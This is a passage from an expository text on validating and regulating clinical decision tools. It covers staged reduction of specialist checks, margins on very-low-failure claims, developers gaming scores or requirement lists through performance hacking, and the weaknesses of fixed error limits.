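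Field data also arrive only after people have started to depend on the tool. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that regulators could set less stringent requirements early in a system's working life. A hospital might first have a specialist check every case, then drop some of the checks after 3,000 cases without a serious error that came without warning, and drop more after 30,000. The regulator would have to admit that early patients face a risk nobody has yet measured well. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this to overstating the technical evidence, because it makes it clear that the decision is about acceptable risk.

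Engineers can also combine tests, design analysis and experience into a model that gives a very low probability of failure, but the claim needs a margin in case the model is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses showing accidents to be extremely improbable are "so often wrong", even without bad faith. If there were a 1% chance that the analysis behind a claim of 1 in a million was mistaken and the true rate was 1 in 1,000, the expected failure rate would be about 11 in a million, with 10 of those 11 due to the possible mistake.

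### Gaming and arbitrary limits

Developers can game a single score by finding the easiest way to raise it, such as making the tool guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. They can also game a list of requirements by putting all their effort into the properties on it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a developer could optimise their metrics without fixing the underlying failures, and that a company might treat good scores as enough reason for early release.

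A list is harder to exploit if its limits pull against each other, as limits on unwarned errors and on availability do.

A developer can also get a bad tool to pass by testing it repeatedly. If the tool has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, a developer who tries it on 14 different samples and reports only the best result has about an even chance of a pass. Van Calster and colleagues call such practices performance hacking, and recommend that researchers publish the test plan beforehand and share their code and data where possible. This advice applies equally to a single score, because a developer can calculate that many times too.

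Limits have one weakness that a score does not. If the limit is 10 unwarned errors in 10,000 cases, a tool passes with 9 errors and fails with 11, although patients would hardly notice the difference. On a test of 30,000 cases, tools with those error rates would make about 27 and 33 errors, a gap that chance could easily produce or reverse. A developer whose tool has already passed also gains nothing under the limit by reducing its errors from 9 to 1. Buyers can give developers a reason to keep improving by ranking the tools that pass, as long as developers have to publish the measured error rate and not just the pass.
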